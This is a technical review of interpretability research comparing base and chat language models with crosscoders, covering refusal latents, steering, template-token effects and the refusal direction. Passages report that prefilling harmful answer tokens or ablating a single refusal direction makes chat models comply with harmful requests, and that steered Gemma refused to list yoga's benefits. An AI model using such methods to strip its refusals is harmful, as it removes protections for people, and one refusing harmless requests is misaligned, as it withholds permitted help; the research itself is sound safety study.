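Minder and colleagues tested the four latents on the same four prompts. Latent 70149 responds to requests for harmful instructions. It reaches 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and is zero on the other three prompts. Latent 20384 is zero on the bomb question and reaches 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" Dumas and colleagues show it reaching 53.5 on a second prompt involving stereotypes. A general refusal latent should be active on both the bomb question and the remark about French people, but each of these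 two is active on only one of them.

Minder and colleagues' summary table swaps the descriptions that their figure of the test prompts gives for latents 24613 and 20384. The figure is more reliable because it shows the prompts and the activation strengths. It also matches the main text, where latent 20384 detects unethical content based on stereotypes, and the text the model produces when that latent's direction is added to its activations. The table's description of 20384 therefore belongs to 24613.

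*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found refusal latents at these positions, without comparing a chat model to its base model. In two chat models, the refusal latents are typically active towards the end of the prompt, on the special chat tokens. Leaving out the last chat tokens made the latents much weaker in both models. The models also refused harmful requests much less often, but the paper attributes this to the unfamiliar format of the shortened prompt and not necessarily to the absence of refusal latents. The drop in the latents' strength is easier to interpret than the drop in refusals, though the unfamiliar format could have affected it too.

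*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares refusal latents across categories of request. It scores each latent by how much more often it is active on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on harmless prompts that it answers. For example, a latent active on 70 percent of the refused prompts and 10 percent of the answered ones would score 0.6. Some high-scoring latents are common to several categories, and others are specific to one. Latents 70149 and 20384 resemble the category-specific ones. A list of chat-only latents could easily miss the common ones, because a general latent for declining a request may have a counterpart in the base model, which was trained on many refusals written by people.

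### Steering with two refusal latents

A latent can match a concept closely without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. They gave Gemma 2 2B the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?" and changed the activation at the input positions in layer 13:

```
h_chat(x)  ←  h_chat(x)  +  α · m_j · d_j,chat
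```

Here d_j,chat is the latent's direction in the chat model, m_j is the highest strength the latent reached on held-out web and chat text, and α sets the size of the change. They applied this change only to the input, because these latents are mainly active on user messages and template tokens, and then let the model write its reply.

With latent 70149 and α = 1, the model first said that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned the knowledge, equipment and safety precautions required. With latent 20384 and α = 5, it began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. Each refusal matches its latent's triggers, which is good evidence that the two directions carry different content. In both cases the model then described how cheese is made.

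Minder and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to recover despite the altered input. A simpler explanation is that the direction was added only at the input positions, so the layer 13 activation of each new reply token was unaltered. Later layers could still draw on the altered positions, but as the reply grew longer, a growing share of the text available to them was unaltered.

The experiment shows what the directions can do when they are very strong, which is limited evidence about normal operation. At α = 1, every input token receives the latent at the highest strength seen in the held-out data, including tokens on which the latent would normally be inactive. For latent 20384, the best effect came at five times that strength, and the steered reply repeats itself, claiming that stereotypes "perpetuate harmful stereotypes". Because the change was applied to both content and template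 tokens, the experiment also can't separate their contributions to the effect.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) applies a similar approach to a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, and measures the effects more systematically. It uses activations from layer 20 at the last token of the assistant header. It looks for one direction that separates harmful prompts from normal ones and another that separates self-reference prompts from normal ones, then steers with the associated latents. It measures how often the model refuses, how far it complies and what vocabulary it uses to refuse. We can't separate these effects in the cheese outputs, because with one prompt per latent we see only that the opening of the reply changed. The steered model might refuse more requests, or it might refuse the same requests in different words.

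### How representative the examined latents are

The evidence that chat-only latents are mostly request latents comes from a small sample. Only 15 of the 134 latents (11 percent) have published descriptions, and about 49 of the roughly 54 that are predominantly active on template tokens have none. Minder and colleagues picked the sample by hand, and someone looking for interesting latents would probably pass over one that is active on every end-of-turn marker.

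Still, there is reason to expect few template detectors among the chat-only latents. The end-of-turn marker has its own starting vector in both the base and chat models, so activations in either model can show that the current token is an end-of-turn marker. A latent that represented only this fact would help reconstruct both models' activations, so the crosscoder would tend to learn it as a shared latent. To be chat-only, a latent must represent something that the base model's activations lack at those tokens, and information about the request is a likely candidate. Measuring how much each latent's strength varies between requests at a fixed template position would show which of the 134 latents detect only the template.

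Minder and colleagues also tested a larger set of latents automatically, 3,176 from each crosscoder. They gave Llama 3.3 70B examples of text that activates a latent, asked it for an explanation, and measured how well the explanation distinguished new activating examples from similar texts that do not activate the latent. The explanations worked about equally well for all the BatchTopK latents, however specific they were to the chat model, but markedly worse for the L1 latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling. This makes it less likely that the hand-picked latents are unusual in being interpretable. A good score does not show that a latent is a request latent, since an explanation such as "end of a turn" could also score well.

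All the strengths and template shares here come from a single middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which is very small by current standards. Later crosscoder work has used larger models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models of 8 to 20 billion parameters and checks selected latents by steering. But it also uses middle layers, and it compares different post-trained models with each other, so it is not a replication of the findings about template tokens.

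An experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that studying other layers would reveal more. They replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one by one with the chat model's. With half the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions, but when asked who had trained them, models at early stages of the replacement said they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after layers 20 to 25 had been replaced. Dumas and colleagues infer that the later layers encode this identity. If so, a dictionary trained at layer 13 may contain no latent for it.

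## How much chat behaviour returns when only template positions are replaced

Steering with two refusal latents changed how one reply about cheese began, but this doesn't show how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on such latents or on the positions where they are active. Minder and colleagues measured both with a hybrid of the base and chat models. They fed the base model's layer 13 activations into the chat model's later layers, put back selected parts of the chat model's own activations, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's.

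### The hybrid run

Minder and colleagues run a conversation through the base and chat models and record the activations at layer 13. They then run the chat model on the same text again, replacing its layer 13 activations with an approximation, h_a(x). The chat model's later layers are unchanged and compute next-token probabilities from this approximation. If h_a(x) is the base model's activation at every token, the base model does the first half of the computation and the chat model does the second half.

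KL divergence measures how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities are from the real chat model's. For two distributions P and Q over the next token t, it is

```
KL( P ‖ Q ) = Σ_t P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )
```

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a rough sense of scale, suppose P is the chat model's distribution, the logarithm is natural, and the chat model is certain about the next token. A divergence of 0.5 then means the hybrid gives that token a probability of about 61 percent, and a divergence of 1.7 means about 18 percent.

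The hybrid predicts each token of a reply that the chat model has already written, so when it predicts the seventh token, its input includes the chat model's first six. If the hybrid wrote its own reply, it could choose a different first word, and the divergence does not capture how that would change the rest of the reply.

To put back a set S of latents, Minder and colleagues add the difference between each latent's two directions to the base model's activation:

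```
h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ_{j in S} f_j(x) · ( d_j,chat − d_j,base )
```

Each term subtracts the latent's contribution to the base model's reconstruction and adds its contribution to the chat model's. If a latent has the same direction in both models, its term is zero, however strongly it activates. A chat-only latent has a base direction close to zero, so its term is close to f_j(x) · d_j,chat.

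If S is empty, the later layers receive the plain base activation. If S contains every latent, the chat model's reconstruction replaces the whole of the base model's reconstruction. What remains of the base model is its reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild:

```
h_all(x) = reconstruction of h_chat(x) + error_base(x)
```

This is the closest the crosscoder's latents can bring the base model's activation to the chat model's.

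### How much the latents recover

Minder and colleagues ran the experiment on 512 chats, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies written by Gemma 2 2B's chat model. The divergence between the base and chat models averaged 0.482 over the full replies and 1.69 over tokens 2 to 10 of each reply, which they call the first nine tokens.

Putting back all the latents cut the divergence by 59 percent over the full replies and by 78 percent over the first nine tokens. The dictionary can therefore represent most of the difference between the two models early in a reply, as far as that difference is present at layer 13.

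They then ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how specific each latent is to the chat model. For the L1 crosscoder, these were all its chat-only latents. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, which has only 134 chat-only latents, they were the 3,176 with the highest relative norm difference. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half cut the divergence by 50 percent and the other half by 6 percent. Both halves contain 1,588 latents, so their size doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap follows from the formula, because a latent whose two directions are similar adds only a short vector.

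In the BatchTopK crosscoder, ranking latents by relative norm difference separated those with a large effect from those with a small one. In the L1 crosscoder, only ranking by latent scaling did. This supports the earlier conclusion that most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are artefacts of its training.

Minder and colleagues also ran the reverse of the run with all latents. They kept the base model's reconstruction and replaced only the error:

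```
h_error(x) = reconstruction of h_base(x) + error_chat(x)
```

Over the full replies, this brought the output at least as close to the real chat model's as putting back all the latents did. The part of the activation that no latent describes therefore carries a lot of information about how to continue a chat reply. Nobody can label that information by inspecting latents, because the dictionary does not capture it.

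Each of the two reductions is at least 59 percent, so they add up to more than 100 percent. This is possible because the later layers are not linear, and one of two overlapping signals may be enough for them. The percentages are therefore not shares of chat behaviour, and a 50 percent reduction from one intervention does not determine how much another could achieve.

### Replacing only the template positions

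For 67 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, at least a third of the activations fall on template tokens. Minder and colleagues wanted to know whether these positions matter for the chat model's behaviour as well as for the latents. They used the same hybrid but chose the activation by token type:

```
h_template(x) = h_chat(x)   if the last token of x is a template token
h_template(x) = h_base(x)   otherwise
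```

This run does not use the crosscoder. A Gemma 2 conversation with one request has nine template tokens before the reply and two after it. With a 100-token request and a 300-token reply, the run would restore the chat model's activation at 11 of 411 positions.

| What Minder and colleagues put back at layer 13 | KL divergence, full replies | KL divergence, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base and chat models compared) | 0.482 | 1.69 |
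| All latents, at every token | 59% lower | 78% lower |
| More chat-specific half of 3,176 latents, at every token | | 50% lower |
| Other half of the 3,176 latents, at every token | | 6% lower |
| Chat model's whole activation, at template tokens only | 0.239 (50% lower) | 0.507 (70% lower) |

Minder and colleagues report that replacing only the template positions did as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. On the first nine tokens the advantage looks larger, a 70 percent reduction against 50 percent, if both reductions start from 1.69. They may have calculated the percentages for the latents from a different starting value, so the safer conclusion is that replacing a few template positions did at least as well as adding 1,588 chat-specific latents at every token.

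When the hybrid predicts the fifth token of a reply, it works from the position of the fourth, a content token that has the base model's activation at layer 13. The improvement must therefore come from the earlier template positions, which have the chat model's activations. The chat model's layers after 13 must use attention to collect useful information from those positions during the reply.

This influence seems to last well beyond the opening. If we assume all replies are the same length, we can use the two averages to make a rough estimate for the rest of the reply.

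| Assumed reply length | Share of the base-to-chat divergence that falls on the first nine tokens | Average on later tokens, nothing put back | Average on later tokens, template positions put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 32% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 300 tokens | 11% | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Under either assumption, replacing only the template positions removes between 40 and 50 percent of the divergence on later tokens. In the table, the models differ much more per token at the start of a reply, but in a reply of 300 tokens almost nine tenths of the total difference would come later.

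### Why the first reply token is missing

In the template run, the last token of the assistant header has the chat model's own activation at layer 13. The model predicts the first token of its reply from this position, so that prediction is almost the same as the real chat model's.

| Token to predict | Position that produces the prediction | Activation there in the template run |
|---|---|---|
| First reply token | last token of the assistant header | chat model's |
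| Second reply token | first reply token | base model's |
| Tenth reply token | ninth reply token | base model's |

The match is imperfect because the later layers at that position also draw on the user's words, which have base activations. But Minder and colleagues note that the divergence on this token would always be almost zero. They left it out of the comparison because including it would have given the template run an advantage over the latent runs.

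The omission matters most for refusals, which are usually recognizable from the first word or two. The 0.507 figure measures how well the hybrid continues a reply whose first word the chat model has chosen, not whether the hybrid would have chosen that word itself. The near-zero divergence suggests that it usually would.

### Positions and latents

The template run replaces all 2,304 numbers at a position, which changes the chat-only latents, any differences in shared latents, and the reconstruction error together. The result shows that template positions matter, but not how much the latents active there contribute. Adding only the chat-only latents, and only at template tokens, would test this directly.

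Some of the gain could also come simply from giving the chat model's later layers more familiar input. Gemma's turn markers are new to the base model, so its activations on them may be unlike anything those layers normally receive. Replacing these nine vectors with familiar ones would then improve the predictions even if the new vectors held nothing about the request, as is certainly true for the four template tokens before the user's first word. To test this, one could take the chat activations for the template positions from a conversation with a different request. If the divergence stayed near 0.239, the hybrid would be benefiting from familiar input, whereas a sharp rise would mean that information about the particular request matters.

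The experiment also cannot measure what post-training changed after layer 13, because the later layers come from the chat model in every run. When Dumas and colleagues replaced layers in Gemma, it named its maker correctly only after they had replaced layers 20 to 25, which suggests that some chat behaviour depends on these later layers.

The template swap leaves half of the divergence over full replies and 30 percent of the divergence over the first nine tokens. Minder and colleagues call this remainder non-negligible. It presumably reflects what the chat model has computed by layer 13 on the words of the request and of its own reply. The experiment with the error term is consistent with this, since the gap between the two models is spread over more of the activation than the chat-specific latents cover.

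Repeating the experiments with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat gave qualitatively similar results with much narrower confidence intervals, although Gemma did not write those replies. Both sets of results are averages over ordinary conversations, where presumably few replies are refusals.

### The first tokens of a reply

The high divergence on the first nine tokens agrees with an earlier finding about safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each token of the answer, the paper measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions, given the preceding tokens. In both model families, the divergence was much higher on the first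 few tokens than on later ones.

Low values later in the reply mean different things in the two experiments because the text differs. Qi and colleagues use harmful answers, where a low value means that once the answer is under way, the chat model predicts nearly the same continuation as the base model. They call this weakness shallow safety alignment. Minder and colleagues use the chat model's own replies to ordinary requests, where a low value means only that a half-written answer is fairly easy to continue.

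Qi and colleagues also showed how strongly a reply's opening words affect the rest of it. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful output for 68.6 percent of the requests, but for only 2.1 percent when they made its reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B's base model, the figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models learn to continue text, and refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into compliance halfway through, so a base model will usually continue a refusal. Conversely, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 percent as Qi and colleagues began the models' replies with more tokens of a harmful answer.

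Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of Qi and colleagues' test cases. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's refusals of 50 harmful requests all began with "I", and 96 percent began with "I cannot fulfill". They used this regularity to build a defence that sets the first reply token to one the model uses in its refusals, then lets the model write the rest normally.

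Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training mainly affects the opening of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model never sees a reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, because people don't write example refusals that way. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model itself generates, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the training signal is weak at late positions. A language model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken, and the paper proves that under this condition the predictions at late positions have only small gradients with respect to the model's weights. Gradients determine how far each training step moves the weights, so nearly all the learning comes from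 the tokens that start the refusal.

Both explanations concern refusals, but the second could extend to other replies. A base model may not answer a question at all, but if it is also given the first sentence of an answer, it will mostly continue that answer. Post-training would then need to change the beginning of a reply most, which fits the 1.69 and 0.482 that Minder and colleagues measured on ordinary requests.

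Later work shows that the pattern depends on how developers train a model. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to reason about safety. On safety data, the trained model's divergence from its starting point stays high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stays very low. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. Both versions differ sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately. For such a model, an average over reply tokens 2 to 10 might cover only the beginning of the assessment and miss the tokens around the decision.

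## Is it the special tokens or the position before the reply?

Chat-only latents could be concentrated on Gemma's template tokens because the turn markers are new to the base model, because the last few template tokens come just before a reply, or because the markers separate one speaker's text from the other's. If the cause is that the markers are new, a high share of these latents on the template mainly reflects a gap in the base model's training, whereas if it is the position before the reply, the same concentration should appear in any chat format.

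### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the unfamiliar-token explanation, the base model's activations on the template markers probably contain little useful information because it wasn't trained on them. Almost anything the chat model represents there would then look new, even concepts the base model represents well on ordinary words. If this is right, chat-only latents should become rare once researchers write the template in ordinary tokens or compare two models that were both trained on the template.

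Under the reply-position explanation, new features should appear at the last position before the model's reply, whether the token there is a marker, a colon or a question mark. The model predicts the first word of its reply from this position, so the information that determines that word must be there by the final layer, and post-training changes the beginnings of replies most. New features should be scarce at positions where the user speaks next.

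Under the turn-boundary explanation, markers act as a kind of punctuation. A language model may collect information about a stretch of text at the token that ends it, such as a full stop, and an end-of-turn marker ends a whole message. If this explanation is right, the features added by chat training should appear at every boundary between turns, including the one after the assistant's reply, and base models should already collect information in a similar way at ordinary delimiters.

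All three explanations could be partly true, but the reply position alone does not easily explain latent 38009, which responds to a refusal the model has just written. In one example from Minder and colleagues, the latent has already reached a strength of 44.8 when the text stops at the header that opens the user's next turn, where the model has no reply to prepare. This is more consistent with a summary of the turn that has just ended, although 38009 is only one of 134 latents.

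### A crosscoder trained on plain-text chats

Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder on chats with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. They also dropped the beginning-of-sequence token, whose activations tend to have unusually large norms, so their data contained none of Gemma's special markers. They suspected that some chat-specific features might be active mostly on the omitted tokens.

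If unfamiliar tokens cause most chat-only latents, this crosscoder should have few such latents, and it does. The table compares crosscoders of the same type, since both use an L1 penalty.

| | Kissane and colleagues, plain text | Minder and colleagues, official template |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Chat-only | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Base-only | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |
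| Shared | 14,652 (89.4%) | 53,569 (72.7%) |

The difference in counts is mostly due to dictionary size. At the larger crosscoder's rate, the smaller one would have about 706 chat-only latents, but it has 265. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template partly explains this remaining gap.

The base-only latents make this less convincing. Their rate is 3.3 times lower in the plain-text crosscoder, while the rate of chat-only latents is 2.7 times lower. Missing markers are an obvious reason for fewer chat-only latents, but it is less obvious why they would lead to fewer base-only latents, unless the base model's activations on the markers are strange enough to need their own latents. A small dictionary would plausibly reduce both rates, because training tends to fill it with the most common concepts, which the two models share.

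Some of the 265 are also false chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues found that 17.7 percent of them have reconstruction ratios within the central 95 percent of the range for shared latents, and that their error ratios are even higher than those in the team's own L1 crosscoder.

Individual latents are more informative here than the rates, though Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful and picked the most interesting. Chat-only latent 2325 appears to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to reply. It does this in plain text, so unfamiliar markers cannot be the cause. Base-only latent 12698 appears to be active when the assistant starts to respond, so the base model seems to have its own representation of the start of an answer, at least in a format made of familiar words. Kissane and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning may need to delete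 and replace older representations of this kind.

The two latents might also be halves of one concept. Both concern the handover from user to assistant, and an L1 crosscoder can split a shared concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent without increasing its training loss. If the chat direction of latent 2325 and the base direction of latent 12698 were nearly parallel, latent 2325 would be weak evidence for a new feature at the end of an instruction.

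### Llama 3 with ordinary tokens in the template

Minder and colleagues replaced Llama 3's markers with double line breaks and hash signs, which already appear in base models' training data, for example in Markdown documents, where four hash signs introduce a heading. Only the order of the tokens was still unusual. They also ran the method on two pairs in which the earlier model had already had chat training. One pair was Gemma 2 2B's chat model and Meditron3, a version trained further on medical text. The other was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason and a version that Nvidia had trained further by reinforcement learning.

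| Earlier and later model | Did the earlier model know the template? | Latents found only in the later model (BatchTopK) | Latents with both ratios below 0.2 (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | no | 134 | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | no, but ordinary tokens replaced the markers | 97 | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | no, but ordinary tokens replaced the markers | 17 | 137 |
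| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | yes | 0 | 13 |
| Reasoning Qwen 1.5B and further-trained version | yes | 0 | 0 |

The Llama 3.1 8B result is a problem for the unfamiliar-token explanation. Llama's crosscoder has 97 chat-only latents, 13 of them false, even though the model received no unfamiliar markers. By the stricter measure in the last column, it has more chat-specific latents than Gemma. Chat training must therefore produce many latents that do not depend on new tokens.

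The 17 chat-only latents in the 1B model are weak evidence for the unfamiliar-token explanation, because Minder and colleagues made the same substitutions in both Llama models. Replacing the markers cannot explain why the 8B model has almost six times as many chat-only latents. The difference could come from model size, from Meta's training, or from the crosscoders, since the 8B crosscoder has about 200 active latents per token and the 1B crosscoder about 100.

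These counts also leave the main question open, because Minder and colleagues do not report template shares for Llama. If the 97 latents are mostly active on the hash signs and line breaks around "assistant", position or turn boundaries matter and the markers' novelty doesn't. If they are mostly active on the words of the request, novelty could still explain much of the concentration in Gemma. The substitution also gives the chat model a format absent from its post-training, which could weaken the features researchers want to count.

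### Pairs in which both models already knew a template

In the medical and reasoning pairs, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents that exist only in the later model. The unfamiliar-token explanation predicts this result, since both models in each pair had already learned their markers.

However, the zeros could also arise because the later training changed the models less. Turning a base model into an assistant changes how it responds to almost any input, whereas further training on medical text adjusts a model that already behaves as an assistant. The last column of the table supports this explanation. Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents are active mainly on content tokens, so if unfamiliar markers were the only difference between these pairs and the original one, many latents active on the words of medical questions should still appear. Only 13 latents have low ratios in the medical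 pair and none do in the reasoning pair, so the later training seems to have added few new features anywhere.

The other two explanations are also consistent with zeros. If the earlier chat model already prepares its replies in the assistant header, or already summarises messages at turn boundaries, the later model inherits this and a crosscoder represents it with shared latents. Comparing two chat models can show that further training did not change what happens at these positions, but not why they became important.

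BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour. A method succeeded if it found a latent whose strongest examples and steering effects matched the behaviour. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on five of the ten models with a setting of 200, and on four with a setting of 400. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the two models, succeeded on all ten. So when a BatchTopK crosscoder finds no change, there may still be one that was too small or too rare for its dictionary to represent separately.

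### What happens when the template is removed

Studies that vary the input format without changing the model also provide evidence on the markers. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. A language model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". Base models, which received plain text, gave disclaimers in 12 percent of replies. Chat models gave them in 36 percent with plain text and 53 percent with the chat template.

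Chat training thus accounts for 24 percentage points without any template tokens, and the template adds 17. Plain text also has a last position before the reply, so position alone can't explain the template's added effect. Because plain text removes both the special markers and the turn boundary, we can't tell from this result which of them produces the extra 17 points.

Maczan also averaged each model's activations at a middle layer in the three conditions. The average for the chat model without a template lies 38 percent of the way along a line from the base model's average to the average for the chat model with its template. The template may not supply the other 62 percent of what chat training added, because changing the format probably shifts the average activation of any model, trained for chat or not. We can't subtract this shift because the experiment has no condition in which the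 base model receives the template. Maczan treats the measurement only as supporting evidence.

A steering test in the same paper shows that special tokens are not necessary for this behaviour. Maczan computed a direction that separates activations with disclaimers from those without, then added it at every token that a chat model generated without a template. Disclaimers rose from 33 to 53 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 75 percent in Gemma 2 9B, about the same rates as with the template (52 and 75 percent). The template seems to activate something that the model can also represent on ordinary words.

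Post-training gives the markers themselves a special role. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a marker's single special token with the same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens. In every pair of models tested, the instruction-tuned model preferred the special token more strongly than its base model did.

### Summaries at punctuation in base models

The turn-boundary explanation leads to a prediction about models with no chat training, and the best evidence for that prediction is older. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of base models. They found a direction in activation space that separates positive from negative text, and looked at where that direction matters.

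In one test, Tigges and colleagues gave a model sentences of the form "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model completed them partly by attending directly from the last token to "great" and "loved". But some attention heads, which move information between positions, also copied the sentiment to the final "movie", where other heads read it. The researchers call this the summarization motif. It also occurs at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own.

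Removing the sentiment direction from the model's activations at every token eliminated 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real movie reviews. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36 percent, nearly half the full effect. The commas therefore held information that the model used later, even though these models had not been trained on chats or turn markers.

*Nugget* (2023), a method for compressing text into a few vectors, offers a reason this should happen at delimiters. It trains a scorer to choose which tokens to keep, and when allowed to keep about one token in ten, the scorer mostly chose commas and similar delimiters. The paper suggests that a model must understand what came before to predict the end of a segment. It also acknowledges an older interpretation, that a head attends to punctuation as a way of doing nothing. The scorer was trained for compression,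 so its choices show where summaries work well rather than where an ordinary model puts them.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set activations to zero at chosen tokens and tested whether models could still answer questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the model could answer using only the activations at full stops and question marks, and performance collapsed without them. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17 but never both sufficient and necessary, so the model also kept the information elsewhere. Minder and colleagues found the template concentration in Gemma models, so GPT-2 is probably a poor guide to the size of that concentration.

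The model's tendency to summarize at boundaries and the unfamiliarity of the template markers could easily both contribute. A base model that collects information at full stops has not learned to do the same on a marker it has not seen in training, and chat training would extend the mechanism to the new token. The content of the summary might be familiar to the base model, but its location would be new, so a crosscoder would class the latent as chat-only. Activity would gather on the template because it marks turn boundaries, and so much of it would count as specific to the chat model because the markers are new. This combination fits the Gemma results and latent 38009 better than any of the three explanations does alone.

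### Information about the reply before it begins

There is also direct evidence that models represent their replies in advance. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations from models processing a prompt. The probes could predict properties of the whole reply, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Latents 69447 and 4622 similarly respond to the requested length and level of detail. A probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. As with those latents, the information may also reflect the request and not a plan.

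The reply-position and turn-boundary explanations are hard to tell apart because the position before a reply is usually also a turn boundary. *ParaScopes* (2025) found a sharp change in Llama 3.2 3B at the double line break between paragraphs, the token where the model typically forms or refines its plan for the next paragraph. Both explanations predict this result, because a paragraph break ends one stretch of text and comes just before another. The result does show that such a change can happen at an ordinary token. The double line break is also the last token of Llama 3's assistant header.

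Other line breaks do not seem to have this role. Earlier work found that a model writing rhyming verse chooses the rhyme at the line break before the final line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for this in open models, using sparse dictionaries to count the active latents that pointed to the coming rhyme at line breaks, at tokens in the middle of lines and at the last token of the prompt. These latents were active at a constant background rate, no higher at line breaks. In one small Qwen model, two latents for a rhyme were weakly active at the line breaks, but the activity disappeared when the paper recorded activations in the way that matched the dictionary's training. A dictionary can miss information, so this does not prove that line breaks hold no plan, but it does suggest that a boundary alone is not enough for a model to prepare what comes next.

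### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing comparisons change several things at once. A better experiment would vary three of them separately while keeping the pair of models, the chats and the dictionary size the same.

The base model's exposure to the markers is the hardest factor to vary. Researchers could continue training the Gemma base model on ordinary documents with turn markers inserted between paragraphs. Without any training as an assistant, it would learn that the markers separate stretches of text. They could then train a crosscoder on this model and the chat model. The other two changes affect only the input. One replaces the markers with ordinary tokens, as in the Llama runs. The other replaces the assistant header with a second user header, so that the same markers appear but the next text comes from the user.

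| Change | If unfamiliar tokens are the cause | If the reply position is the cause | If turn boundaries are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model trained on documents with markers | most chat-only latents on the template disappear | little change | latents remain only for summaries of concepts that are new to the chat model |
| Ordinary tokens in place of markers | template share falls to the baseline | activity stays high just before the reply | activity stays high at every boundary |
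| User header in place of assistant header | little change | activity falls on the header | little change on the end-of-turn marker |

The predictions differ by position, so researchers would need each latent's average strength on every template token, not only its template share. The second user header is also an unusual input for a chat model, so a drop in activity there could partly reflect an unfamiliar sequence. Researchers could check this at the boundary after the assistant's reply, which occurs in every conversation of more than one turn.

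None of this requires much computing power. Minder and colleagues estimate that training one of their Gemma crosscoders takes about 10 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and that all the experiments in their paper take about 180 hours on the faster H100. Measuring where the 97 chat-only latents of Llama 3.1 8B are active needs the least computing power, because it requires no new crosscoder. It would show whether these latents concentrate on the template when the tokens in it are ordinary.

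## Where in the prompt harmfulness and refusal are represented

Refusal allows a more direct test of what template positions represent, because researchers can sort prompts by whether a model refuses them and compare the activations at each token. A model that refuses dangerous requests needs some signal that a request is harmful and some signal that starts the refusal. These could be the same signal, and they could arise on the words of the request or on the template tokens after it.

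### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer and every post-instruction token. For position i and layer l, they subtracted one average from the other:

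```
r(i, l) = mean of h(i, l) over harmful prompts − mean of h(i, l) over harmless prompts
```

The topics and wording of individual prompts should largely cancel out in the averages, which leaves what the harmful prompts have in common. A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 160 such vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose one by checking on 64 further prompts that removing the direction made refusals less likely and adding it made them more likely. They also required that removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They left out the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal.

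Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, at every layer and token. With the direction removed, the models stopped refusing many of the 100 new harmful requests they had almost always refused before. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the removal, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 percent, while refusals of benign requests stayed at zero.

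The post-instruction token that gave the best direction differed between models.

| Position of the chosen direction | Models |
|---|---|
| Last post-instruction token | Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B; Yi 34B; Gemma 7B; Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Second from last | Gemma 2B |
| Fifth from last | Yi 6B; Llama 3 8B and 70B |

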